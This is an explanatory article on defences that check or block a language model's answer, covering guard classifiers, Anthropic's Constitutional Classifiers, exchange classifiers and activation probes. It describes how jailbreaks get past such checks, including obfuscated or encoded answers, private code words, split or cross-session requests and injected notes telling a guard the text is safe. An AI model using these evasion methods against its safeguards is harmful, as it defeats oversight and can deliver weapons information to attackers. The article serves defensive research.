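# Defences against jailbreaks that block or change a model's answer

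## What these defences are and which attacks they face

A jailbreak is a prompt, or a series of prompts, that gets a language model to produce content its developers trained it to refuse, such as working malware or directions for making a nerve agent. Refusal training has never stopped jailbreaks completely, so developers add further defences around their models. Many of these examine the request. An output defence acts on the answer, after the model has generated some or all of it. It may replace the answer with a refusal, rewrite it, or have the model produce several answers and use a vote to decide what to return. The model it protects is called the target model.

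### How a model writes and how it learns to refuse

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it takes the prompt and any answer so far, assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, picks one, and adds it to the text. The model learns these probabilities from enormous collections of web text, some of which is malicious code or instructions for crimes. Safety training suppresses this knowledge without removing it (Dhahbi and Thimmaraju, 2026, *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses*), so a jailbreak can still draw it out.

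Developers teach refusal mainly by fine-tuning the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, and by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. Much of the effect is on the first few words of the answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave 330 harmful instructions to Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model from Meta, and 96.1% of its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The version of the model without safety training gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time, but only 2.1% of the time when they forced its answers to begin "I apologize, but I cannot". Conversely, when safety-trained models were given the opening tokens of a harmful answer, the share of harmful answers rose from almost zero to more than half.

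*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why safety training mainly affects the start of an answer. A model that predicts the next token tends to continue in the direction the answer has already taken. Once a training example has opened with a refusal, even a model without safety training predicts the rest of the refusal with high confidence, so those later tokens produce little error and training barely changes the model there. The same group found that inserting a short harmful phrase into the middle of a refusal could turn the remainder harmful, even after a long and proper-looking start, so people checking answers can't rely on the opening alone. Training can be made to affect later tokens more. A staged training method in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly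 as a standard method between the 20th and 100th token.

*Jailbroken* (2023) gave two reasons that later papers still cite for why rewording a request can get past a model's refusal. First, training rewards the model both for following instructions and for refusing harmful ones. These aims can conflict, and an attacker can word a request so that the model follows it instead of refusing. Second, general training covers far more kinds of text than refusal training does, so a model may understand a request in a rare language or a cipher without having learned to refuse it in that form.

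### Four places for a defence

*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) sorts defences into six stages, from training to the final screening of the answer, but four stages are enough for most purposes.

A defence can act on the prompt, inside the model, on the choice of each token, or on the answer. Defences that act on the prompt block it or reword it. An early example is the perplexity filter, which measures how improbable a text is under a language model and rejects prompts that score too high. Defences inside the model include refusal training and methods that check the model's internal activity for signs of a jailbreak as it processes a prompt. Defences that act on the choice of each token shift the probabilities towards safer continuations, or have the model assess its own partial text and back up. *DoubtProbe* (2026) names SafeDecoding and RAIN as examples of this token-level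 type.

The last two are easy to confuse because both can operate while the model is writing. A defence on token choice changes what the model writes, while an output defence controls only what happens to the text the model produces.

### What counts as an output defence

The target model *M* takes a prompt *x* and produces an answer *y* = *M*(*x*). An output defence is a function *D* that takes *y*, and sometimes *x*, and returns *y* unchanged, a changed answer *y′*, or a refusal *r*. The user receives only the defence's output, *D*(*x*, *M*(*x*)).

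This is a little wider than the definition of a guardrail in *SoK*, a survey by Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025). Their guardrail returns "allow" or "block", and a block replaces the answer with a safe stock reply. The wider definition also covers defences that rewrite an answer or cut part of it, which *MT-JailBench* (2026) lists alongside outright replacement, and defences that discard an answer and ask the model for another.

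Three kinds of defence sit near the edge of the definition.

Smoothing runs several altered copies of a prompt through the model and decides by a vote over the answers. The best-known version comes from Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, and researchers disagree about where it belongs. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, audit it as an input-side defence. *DoubtProbe* puts it with SafeDecoding, and the *SoK* survey files it under checks on the answer. The survey has the better case. In the notation of Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, the decision is

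*z* = mode( J(*y*₁), …, J(*y*ₙ) ),

where J labels each answer as a refusal or not and the mode is the most common label. The user then gets an answer picked at random from those that carry the winning label. Altering the prompts settles nothing until there are answers to compare, so smoothing counts as an output defence, with the small adjustment that *D* receives *n* answers instead of one. A related method called Erase-and-Check falls outside. It deletes stretches of the prompt and runs a safety filter on each remainder, and the target model need not answer at all.

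Back-translation has a model guess the prompt from the answer alone, then tests whether the target model refuses the guessed prompt. *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) proposed the method and compares it mainly with defences that clean up prompts. Back-translation meets the definition used here because the procedure as a whole takes in the answer *y* and returns either *y* or a refusal. Its last step does depend on how the target model responds to a prompt, but that prompt is derived from the answer.

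A streaming check runs while the model is writing, before there is a finished *y*. It applies *D* repeatedly to the part of the answer written so far and stops the model at the first refusal. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Some of the system's checks are probes, small linear classifiers that take the target model's internal activations as input instead of its text. Probes still count as defences of this kind because their output determines whether the answer continues.

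### The argument for checking answers

It makes sense to check the model's answer because an attacker can vary a prompt endlessly, but every successful attack must produce a harmful answer. The model also writes the answer itself, so the attacker can shape it only indirectly.

Prompts vary endlessly, so defences that read only the prompt can miss attacks. Perplexity filters are built to catch nonsense strings, which usually stand out, but when Pratap and colleagues ran one against fluent, human-readable jailbreaks, it flagged none of 3,000 test records. Plain requests can also get through. In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026), a classifier that screened requests for risk cleared 116 of 300 harmful ones as safe. The model's answer gives a defence more information to use. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with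 Draft Models* (2026) gives an example in which a guard model passes a prompt as safe, then flags the same prompt when given the answer as well.

The argument is strongest when the defender knows exactly what the model must not output. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) studied a related problem, how to keep a model from leaking three secret codes in its hidden instructions. The automated attacker used more than 40 strategies and learned from each round. Every defence that relied on the model itself to protect the codes failed within 300 rounds. A simple filter that blocked any response containing a piece of the hidden instructions had no recorded leaks in 15,000 attacks. That result partly reflects how the study counted leaks. The scorer also searched for exact strings, so neither it nor the filter would have caught a code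 that the model spelled backwards.

That loophole points to the weakest premise, that the harm turns up in the answer. An attacker can tell the model to phrase its reply in a form the check cannot recognise. The harm may also be spread across several answers. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that guardrails in general assume harm shows in individual prompts or responses, while a series of harmless-looking steps can add up to a harmful result.

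Some evidence suggests that attackers do well against these defences. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju tried 13 evasion techniques on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, giving partial credit for partial leaks. Techniques aimed at checks on the output scored 72 to 79%, compared with 13% for those aimed at literal matching of words in the prompt. Because the companies do not disclose what filters they run, we can learn from this which techniques worked on those 2025 models, but much less about which layer failed.

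### Attacks sorted by the answer they produce

Surveys usually sort jailbreaks by how the attacker makes them. For instance, *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) has categories for hand-written prompts, automated optimisation and attacks that other AI systems carry out. For output defences, it is more useful to sort jailbreaks by what the resulting answer looks like.

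**Optimised nonsense suffixes.** The attacker uses a computer search to find a string of characters that, when added to a harmful request, makes the model likely to begin its answer by agreeing. Although the prompt looks bizarre, the answer is ordinary prose that does what the request asked, usually after a cheerful first line. A check on the answer can ignore the suffix, which makes these the easiest attacks for output defences to handle.

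**Persuasive and role-play rewrites** wrap the request in fluent text, such as a story, a research project or a character with unusual permissions. The harmful content is usually readable but written as dialogue or a chapter of a novel, so the check has to distinguish harmless fiction from usable instructions. The personas common in 2023 no longer work well. Luo and Han found that well-known persona prompts worked on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 at most 1% of the time, less often than simply asking. A template that hid the request inside another task succeeded for 98% of the forbidden goals on GPT-4o and 60% on Claude Sonnet 4, though it was allowed more attempts.

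**Obfuscated answers.** The attacker tells the model to reply in an encoding, in code words or in metaphor. In one published example, the whole exchange is a riddle, and the answer describes how to make hydrochloric acid without naming any chemicals. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish standard encodings, which anyone who knows them can read without the prompt, from private code words, some of which make sense only with the conversation that defined them. Disguising an answer can also make it less accurate, and so less useful to the attacker. On a test of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, and 32.3% and 49% under two attacks that combined obfuscation with broken-up requests. The gap between the two attack scores is worrying because it suggests that a patient attacker could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

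**Requests split up and reassembled.** The attacker scatters the pieces of a question through a long, innocent-looking context, such as the functions of a computer program, and has the model put them together and respond. Splitting hides the request from a check on the prompt, but the answer may still be plainly harmful, so attackers often add obfuscation. The pieces can also come one turn at a time within a conversation. Each answer may then hold only a fragment, and a check needs the earlier turns to make sense of it. Pratap and colleagues tested a monitor that added up signs of harm from turn to turn, and it failed to flag 87.9% of the successful jailbreaks.

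**Requests spread over many conversations.** *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this class with a harmless robotics project. Someone asks about battery chemistry in one conversation, motor torque in another and sensor calibration in a third, then combines the answers. A weapons project can be split up in the same way. The researchers broke 600 harmful aims into five neutral questions each, and eight models answered about 90% of the questions without any refusal. Strictly speaking, this is not a jailbreak, because the model produces nothing it was trained to refuse. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) observes that the attacker doesn't need to trick the model when every question is harmless in itself. The attack is included here because it gets the attacker the same thing as a jailbreak, and because a check that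 reads each answer alone would find nothing harmful.

### The four outcomes of a check

Whatever the attack, a check that can only block or release an answer has four possible outcomes.

| | The check blocks | The check lets the answer through |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful exchange** | Correct block | Miss |
| **Harmless exchange** | False positive | Correct pass |

The rows describe the exchange, not the intentions of the person asking. If the target model refuses a jailbreak by itself, its answer is harmless, and letting it through is a correct pass. An attack therefore succeeds only when the model complies and the check misses it. The *SoK* survey reports the share of attempts that get past the guardrail separately from the share that succeed overall, because the overall success rate can be low even with a poor check if the model refuses most jailbreaks itself.

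Most checks give each answer a score and block it if the score is above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful answers but also causes more false positives. A company running a check on live traffic can easily measure its flag rate, the share of all exchanges that the check blocks. This rate includes both correct blocks and false positives, and a person or another model has to judge the blocked exchanges to tell them apart.

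## Filters and trained classifiers that block an answer

The simplest output defence searches each answer for text that must never appear in it. Deep and colleagues, most of whom work at Swept AI, which sells security testing, tested one such filter, and it kept three secret codes from leaking in 15,000 attacks. A second language model wrote the attacks, ten per round. Some reworked the five that had come closest to succeeding, and others used strategies the model had tried little or not at all. Without the filter, the study's other defences combined allowed leaks in 23 of 5,000 attacks, although none of those leaks included a code.

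The researchers give three explanations for the filter's success. It works independently of the model, so the story that got the model to reveal a code doesn't matter. It is deterministic, so no wording can make it let a matching string through. And it only has to look for a small, known set of strings, however many ways there are to ask for them.

The last explanation probably matters most. Another defence in the study screened prompts for known attack patterns and passed those that matched none to a language model for a second check. The pattern search was as deterministic as the output filter and as independent of the target model, yet this defence was the first to fail badly. It did so in round 39, ten rounds before the defence that only told the model never to reveal its credentials.

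Suppose the code is RK-4417 and the attacker gets the model to write it with one character on each line, or in Base64, a standard encoding that turns text into a different string of letters and digits. The filter finds no match, and the attacker recovers the code in seconds. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. A defender can remove line breaks and decode common encodings before searching, but each fix covers one disguise, and a defender can't anticipate them all. The attacker could next ask for a poem whose first letters spell the code. The researchers suggest adding a check of the answer's meaning, and accept that such a check can't be fully deterministic.

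### The Purple Problem

The spelled-out code gets through even though the filter applies its rule correctly. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan, 2024) distinguishes this kind of failure, a bad definition, from a failure of enforcement. Let *D\** be the set of answers that are actually unsafe, and *D̂* the set that the defence treats as unsafe. If an answer is in *D\** but not in *D̂*, the definition is bad. If the system delivers an answer that is in *D̂*, enforcement has failed, though the definition may be fine.

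To study enforcement alone, they needed a definition with no gap between the two sets, so they declared an answer unsafe if and only if it contains the string "purple" or "Purple". They had ChatGPT write 3,552 questions that invite the word, on subjects from fairy tales to sport, and tried to stop three small open models from using it. The attackers knew every detail of the defence. Without a defence, the models avoided the word on 11 to 15% of the test questions.

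Fine-tuning the models to prefer answers without the word raised the avoidance rate to 100% on ordinary questions, but optimised nonsense suffixes cut it to 3.5% or less. After the researchers retrained the models with such suffixes in the training prompts, the models avoided the word every time when tested on new suffixes of the same kind. Suffixes optimised against the retrained models still cut the rate to between 0 and 8.7%, though finding them took more computation. For one model, the suffix grew from 20 tokens to 300, and the search from 100 steps to 2,300.

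Defences applied to the prompt did little better. Kim and colleagues added three of them, one at a time, to the fine-tuned models: paraphrasing the prompt, showing the model examples of refusals, and rejecting improbable text with a perplexity filter. Against attacks designed for each defence, the models avoided the word between 0 and 37.5% of the time. Pasting a dull passage about grocery shopping several times in front of the suffix was enough to beat the perplexity filter, because it made the whole prompt look more probable than an ordinary question.

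If an output filter withholds every answer that contains the word "purple", no prompt can make the system deliver one. No experiment is needed to show this, but the protection depends entirely on how the filter defines a forbidden answer. This one would let through "PURPLE" or "violet". That is harmless in a game about colours, but similar gaps would be dangerous in a filter meant to block information about nerve agents.

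Kim and colleagues also tried output filters that used the definitions of harm from real safety tests. One test, DecodingTrust, measures toxicity with Perspective API, a tool for detecting abusive comments. When they used the same tool as the filter, the measured toxicity of five models fell to zero from between 32% and 92%, with no loss on a reading-comprehension test. They point out that this result is circular, because the filter removed exactly the answers that the test would have counted. They then filtered with the classifier that judges answers in HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. This filter also enforced its definition perfectly, but under that definition it rejected 64.3% of one model's answers on the reading test and cut the model's score from 51.7 to 16.8.

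### Learning the definition from examples

A trained classifier learns to tell harmful text from harmless text using labelled examples, because no one can list every text that would help someone build a bomb. Social media companies already had classifiers for abusive posts, but these applied a fixed policy and did not distinguish a user's request for something harmful from a model's answer that supplies it.

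In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) at Meta turned a language model into a classifier for conversations with AI. They collected prompts from an existing dataset about harmful requests and had Llama models write both compliant answers and refusals. Meta's red team, whose job is to attack the company's own systems, labelled 13,997 prompts and responses as safe or unsafe and sorted the unsafe ones into six categories, such as criminal planning and illegal weapons. The researchers fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on three quarters of this data and tested it on the rest.

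Llama Guard receives a list of categories with descriptions, the conversation, and an instruction to judge either the user or the model. It writes "safe" or "unsafe" as its first token, followed by any violated categories. The probability of that first token is the score. Because the categories are part of the input text, a developer can change them without retraining. To teach Llama Guard to apply only the listed categories, the team removed the violated categories from the list in some training examples and changed the label to "safe".

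Llama Guard scored 0.953 on answers from Meta's own test set, compared with 0.769 for OpenAI's moderation tool and 0.699 for Perspective API. The score has a maximum of 1 and combines precision (the share of blocked items that are harmful) with recall (the share of harmful items that are blocked) across all possible thresholds. But the test set followed Meta's policy. On prompts that OpenAI had labelled under its own policy, OpenAI's tool scored slightly higher than Llama Guard, 0.856 to 0.847. Much of the apparent accuracy in these comparisons comes from the classifier and the test set sharing a definition of harmful content.

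### How a threshold works

A usual way to choose the threshold *τ* is to fix the highest tolerable false-positive rate *α* and then find the value that catches the most harm within it:

maximise TPR(*τ*) subject to FPR(*τ*) ≤ *α*.

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful answers that the filter blocks, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless answers that it blocks. The best threshold is normally the lowest one that keeps the FPR within the chosen limit. Setting that limit requires a judgement about how much inconvenience to harmless users is acceptable.

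A guard can use a different threshold for each category of harm. *PGuard*, which Alibaba released in November 2026, produces a probability for each category and compares it with that category's threshold, with separate settings for prompts and answers. A company could then block text about weapons at a low score and crude language only at a high one.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), also from Alibaba, describes a coarser control. Qwen3Guard labels text as safe, controversial or unsafe. Strict mode treats controversial text as unsafe, and loose mode treats it as safe. To label the training data, the developers trained a stricter and a more lenient model on differently balanced data and labelled text as controversial when the two disagreed.

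### Open guard models since Llama Guard

Meta's compressed third-generation guard, described in *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (2024), keeps the basic design. It outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and accepts either a prompt alone or a prompt with its answer. Other groups have extended the design. For example, WildGuard, one of the guards that *ExpGuard* (2026) reviews, also reports whether the model refused. When these guards judge an answer, they generally take the prompt as input too, so they are exchange classifiers rather than output-only ones.

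Training sets have grown much larger. Qwen3Guard's developers used more than 1.19 million examples, and the guard covers 119 languages and dialects, while Llama Guard's training was almost entirely in English. Qwen3Guard's developers had trouble finding harmful answers because safety-trained models rarely write them, so they generated some with models that had no safety training.

Some newer guards take a full written policy as input. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* presents two open models, released in October 2025, that read a developer's policy at the time of use and reason about it before deciding. In the accompanying *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, OpenAI tested them on several policies at once. The larger model labelled 46.3% of texts correctly under every policy, more than the much bigger GPT-5. One wrong label made the whole text count as a failure,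 so the model's share of correct individual labels could be higher.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *REALGUARD*, compared their own guard with many others. The table shows some of their results for judging answers. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall at one threshold. The scores here are on a scale of 0 to 100 and averaged over several test sets.

| Guard | Year | F1 on answers | Time per check |
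|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3-8B | 2024 | 65.1 | 29 ms |
| WildGuard | 2024 | 77.9 | 74 ms |
| Llama Guard 4-12B | 2025 | 64.4 | 62 ms |
| GuardReasoner-8B | 2025 | 81.0 | 792 ms |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, strict mode | 2025 | 81.3 | 64 ms |
| RealGuard-8B | 2026 | 81.6 | 57 ms |

The best score rose by less than four points between 2024 and 2026. A guard that writes out its reasoning before the verdict, such as GuardReasoner, takes more than ten times as long, with no clear evidence that it judges answers more accurately. In support of this, *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports that a 2-billion-parameter guard that outputs only a label beats larger reasoning guards on average, although the reasoning guards are slightly ahead on HarmBench.

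According to *GLiGuard* (2026), HarmBench tests resistance to attacks, while SafeRLHF and BeaverTails, which supply about two thirds of the text answers in such comparisons, are general collections of model outputs labelled for harm. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives similar F1 scores on HarmBench for Llama Guard 3 (84.5), WildGuard (86.3) and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard in strict mode (86.7), but on SafeRLHF the same three score 45.2, 64.2 and 69.8. The Qwen team notes that guards and test sets often follow conflicting policies, so Llama Guard's poor averages may be due as much to a different definition of harm as to weaker detection.

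The share of harmful content these guards are found to catch varies widely with the test. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) independently compared 33 systems, including general models such as GPT-5.4 instructed to act as moderators. The best specialised guards and the best general models both detected 93 to 96% of harmful content, and the specialised ones typically ran about five times faster. But in the robustness test of *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), Llama Guard 4 missed 69% of harmful answers, and two stronger guards, from the YuFeng-XGuard and Nemotron families, missed 43% and 42%.

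The tests differ in difficulty. Waibl and colleagues used clear-cut requests and left out borderline cases. Their harmful answers came from a model with no refusal training. The two stronger guards in the other test also blocked almost no harmless answers, so lower thresholds might have caught more harmful ones. A good open guard will probably stop a plainly harmful answer, but neither figure measures how well it would hold up against someone who spends days trying to beat it.

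### How Constitutional Classifiers work

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Anthropic tested, the predecessor of the one Cunningham and colleagues later built. It targeted only universal jailbreaks, which are single prompting strategies that work on most or all forbidden questions in a domain, in this case chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers reasoned that an amateur trying to make such a weapon needs correct, detailed answers to many questions in a row, so one answer would help little.

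The system has two classifiers, one that checks the prompt and one that checks only the answer. Development starts with a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules that describe forbidden and permitted content. For example, the rules on chemical weapons forbid help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals but permit explanations of school chemistry. Without the rules on permitted content, the classifiers learn to block anything that resembles chemistry.

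The team then uses a model without refusal training to write questions for every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes any refusals. The team augments the data by translating the examples, paraphrasing them, rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks and combining these changes. A further model generates new attacks from descriptions of old ones. To limit false positives, the team adds harmless questions and answers from outside contractors. If a new danger appears, the team can edit the rules and generate new data without collecting and labelling examples by hand.

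For the output classifier, the team fine-tunes a language model that has an extra component for producing a harm score. The classifier gives a score at every token, and each score estimates whether the *complete* answer will turn out harmful, given only the part written so far. Let *p*ₜ be the score after token *t*, and let *c* be 1 if the full answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. Training minimises

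*λ* · L(next token) + Σₜ BCE(*c*, *p*ₜ).

BCE is binary cross-entropy, a standard penalty that grows as the score moves away from the correct label. The first term maintains the model's ability to predict text, and *λ* sets its weight.

In use, the system can't reverse a decision to stop an answer. The decision therefore depends on the highest score so far, and a single false alarm in the middle of a harmless answer will cut it off. Training directly on the highest score matches this, but it corrects the classifier at only one token per answer and can be unstable. The team starts by training on each token's separate score and gradually shifts to the highest score so far, completing the change three quarters of the way through training.

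The team tried many pairs of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false positives. On multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chats with ChatGPT, the classifiers could add no more than half a percentage point to the false-positive rate. The limit was 5% on single WildChat questions and 5 percentage points on a set of harmless prompts that look harmful.

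Scoring an answer at each token helps only if the score crosses the blocking threshold before the user sees harmful details. Researchers took the jailbreaks that the output classifier had stopped, cut each answer where it was blocked, and had a model examine the text the user would already have seen. The model found harmful details in 117 cases, about 1.2% of the 10,000 attempts in that test.

### Red-teaming and the public demo

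In Anthropic's first test, which used a prototype, 183 active participants tried over two months to get answers to ten forbidden questions, with a reward of up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues estimate that they spent over 3,000 hours, the low end of an estimate based partly on participants' own reports. The participants submitted 113 jailbreaks for grading against answers from a model without safeguards. No jailbreak got at least half as much detail as those answers on all ten questions. No single jailbreak got full detail on more than five questions, and no participant got it on more than six with all their jailbreaks combined.

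The highest-scoring attempts often exploited the grading, either by rewording a question until it was nearly innocent or by producing very long answers that picked up points through volume. The team traced one report of an apparent universal jailbreak to a software fault that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged the answer.

The prototype behind these results refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chat service, which made it impractical to deploy. The often-quoted small increase in refusals comes from a later system with smaller classifiers, more rules about permitted content, new thresholds and a constitution that covered only chemical weapons. On a sample of 5,000 real conversations, that system raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

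Anthropic tested the later system on 10,000 computer-generated jailbreaks. According to its post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 86% succeeded against Claude alone and 4.4% with the classifiers in place. The system still refused over 95% of jailbreaks that used techniques absent from the training data. Bigger classifiers, more training data and more kinds of augmentation all tended to improve detection.

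The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The output classifier accounts for very little of this, because it read only about 3% of the text that the two classifiers processed. The average exchange in the team's sampled traffic had about 19,300 tokens of prompt and 600 of answer.

In February 2025 Anthropic ran a week-long public demo with eight questions about chemical weapons. Nearly 14,000 people tried it, and the 339 who passed at least one question spent about 3,700 hours on the demo. No one passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four entrants later did. Anthropic judged one of their four methods to be a true universal jailbreak and another a borderline case. The successful strategies included ciphers that hid the answer from the output classifier, harmless words in place of chemical names, role-play, and prompt injection, which means planting instructions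 in text that a model is supposed to treat as data.

Anthropic's post lists two ways the demo was easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was good enough, whereas someone making a weapon could learn this only by trying the answer out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, while a company using them in a real product could fix weaknesses as they appeared. Still, people who adapted their attacks to the system broke it within a week, even though it had blocked almost every automated jailbreak.

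### Can an attacker fool the classifier as well?

The demo supports an obvious objection to trained classifiers. A classifier is a neural network, like the model it protects, and researchers have known for over a decade that carefully altered inputs can make neural networks fail. A string filter doesn't have this weakness within its narrow task. Inan and colleagues warned in 2023 that Llama Guard might be vulnerable to prompt injection. For instance, an attacker could get the target model to end its answer with a note to Llama Guard that the text is safe.

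Defenders reply that the attacker must fool both the model and the filter with one prompt. The prompt *x* must produce an answer *M*(*x*) that is harmful and useful but whose score *s*(*M*(*x*)) stays below the threshold. Sharma and colleagues compare the layers of their system to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places.

If the model's refusal training and the classifier failed independently, an attack's chance of getting past both would be the product of the two failure rates. A model that answers 14% of attacks, behind a classifier that misses 10% of those answers, would let through 1.4%. In practice the failures are sometimes linked. A cipher, for example, can get a request past the refusal training and also make the answer unreadable to the classifier.

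Measurements suggest that adding an output classifier still helps considerably. Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of the red-teamers' prompts against different versions of their system. About 14% succeeded against the safety-trained model alone, 2% against the model with an input classifier, and 0.5% against the model with both input and output classifiers. The input classifier therefore stopped most of the successful prompts, and the output classifier stopped about three quarters of the rest.

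Output classifiers also did better on unfamiliar jailbreaks than on familiar ones, which surprised the researchers. They suggest two reasons. A jailbreak can be new to the prompt classifier and still produce the kind of answer the output classifier was trained on. Some unfamiliar jailbreaks also made the model write worse answers, which may have looked more suspicious.

A classifier that checks only the model's answer is weakest when the attacker's prompt sets up a private code. If the prompt tells the model to write "water" wherever it means a particular poison, the answer looks like instructions about water. Sharma and colleagues knew of this gap and trained the input classifier to block attempts to set up such codes. The check on the answer therefore depends on the input classifier detecting the code in the prompt.

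## Judging the answer with its prompt, while it is being written

Attackers found codes that Anthropic's input classifier missed. In further tests of the 2025 design, some attackers got the model to call dangerous reagents "food flavorings". Cunningham and colleagues report that such substitutions got past the output classifier, which was given only the answer.

More training can't fully close this gap. Suppose two people receive the same text *y* about mixing flavourings. One asked about flavourings in the prompt *x*₁, and the other set up a code in *x*₂. An output-only classifier gives both answers the same score *s*(*y*), so any threshold that blocks the coded answer also blocks the innocent one. An exchange classifier computes *s*(*x*, *y*), so it can score the two differently. Real coded answers seldom read exactly like innocent ones. They may mention laboratory equipment that no cook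 would use, so an output-only classifier will catch some of them.

### One classifier in place of two

Anthropic's exchange classifier first scores the prompt alone, as the old input classifier did. Once the model starts answering, the classifier scores the conversation again whenever a new batch of tokens arrives. The system stores and reuses its computations on the prompt, because reprocessing a long prompt each time would take a lot of compute.

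Cunningham and colleagues ran their standard input classifier, a fine-tuned version of Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 3.5, on the prompt and answer together, with no special training for this use. It replaced both older classifiers, though they note that it could also run alongside an output-only one.

The change should also help against requests that an attacker splits into pieces. The model has to reassemble the pieces before it can answer, and the result often resembles the ciphers that the classifier has learned to block.

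Anthropic paid outside red-teamers to look for universal jailbreaks of this system and of a rebuilt version of the 2025 pair, using eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Language models graded each answer against a list of key details. As before, an answer had to score at least half as much as one from a model without safeguards to count as a success. Cunningham and colleagues call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeded on more than five of the eight questions.

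The red-teamers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in the older pair of classifiers with about 695,000 queries, and two in the exchange classifier with about 226,000. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions, and took an average of 27 hours to find by the red-teamers' own estimates. Only one attack on the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours to find. The exchange classifier needed 50% more computing power than the older pair, because a larger model processed the answers.

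### Saving the expensive check for suspicious exchanges

Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, so running a large classifier on all of them is wasteful. A cascade runs a small classifier on every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a larger classifier, which decides whether to block. A false alarm at the first stage uses some extra computing time but doesn't interrupt the user, so that stage can use a low threshold and a fairly crude model.

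In Anthropic's cascade, the first stage was an internal model about a third of the size of the second, a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5. About 10% of traffic reached the second stage. The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier, but most of that saving came from newer models and better engineering, which had already made the updated second-stage classifier use three times less compute than the old one. The cascade itself reduced compute by a further factor of about 1.8.

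A cascade blocks a harmful exchange only if both the small first classifier and the large second one flag it, so it misses every attack that the first one misses. The team therefore set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from its earlier red-teaming. Outside red-teamers then found five high-risk vulnerabilities in about 569,000 queries, after an average of 33 hours each. None of the five got the model to answer all eight questions in enough detail.

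The first stage now used 77% of the total compute because every exchange passed through it. The next step was to replace it with something that needed less compute.

### Scoring the model's own activations

As the target model writes, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, at every token. A probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. Let *ψ*ₜ be the activations from all layers at token *t*, joined into one list. The probe computes

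*z*ₜ = *W* · *ψ*ₜ + *b* and *p*ₜ = σ(*z*ₜ),

where training sets *W* and *b*. The raw score *z*ₜ is called a logit. The sigmoid function σ converts it into a probability of harm between 0 and 1, with a logit of 0 corresponding to 50%.

The target model has to compute its activations anyway, so a probe that reads them adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. A probe on all its layers would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier the size of the smaller Gemma 3 4B.

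One token can produce a stray high score, and in a streaming check a single false alarm ends the answer. During training, the team therefore replaced each logit with the average over a window of 16 tokens:

*z̄*ₜ = (*z*ₜ + *z*ₜ₋₁ + … + *z*ₜ₋₁₅) / 16.

Much shorter and much longer windows gave worse results. In use, the system keeps a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens, because this requires storing only one number.

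A harder problem is that each training label applies to a whole exchange. Two answers might open with the same paragraph on the history of pesticides, after which one explains how to make a nerve agent and the other stays harmless. The opening then appears in the training data once labelled "harmful" and once labelled "harmless", so a standard loss pushes the probe to score it at 50%. The probe should instead score the opening as harmless and change its score only if the answer turns dangerous.

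The team's solution was to weight each token by the probe's own score. With *c* equal to 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one, the loss is

L = Σₜ *ω*ₜ · BCE(*c*, σ(*z̄*ₜ)), where *ω*ₜ = exp(*z̄*ₜ/*τ*) / Σₛ exp(*z̄*ₛ/*τ*).

BCE is the penalty Anthropic used to train its 2025 output classifier. The constant *τ*, here a temperature and not a threshold, controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. The team set it to 1.

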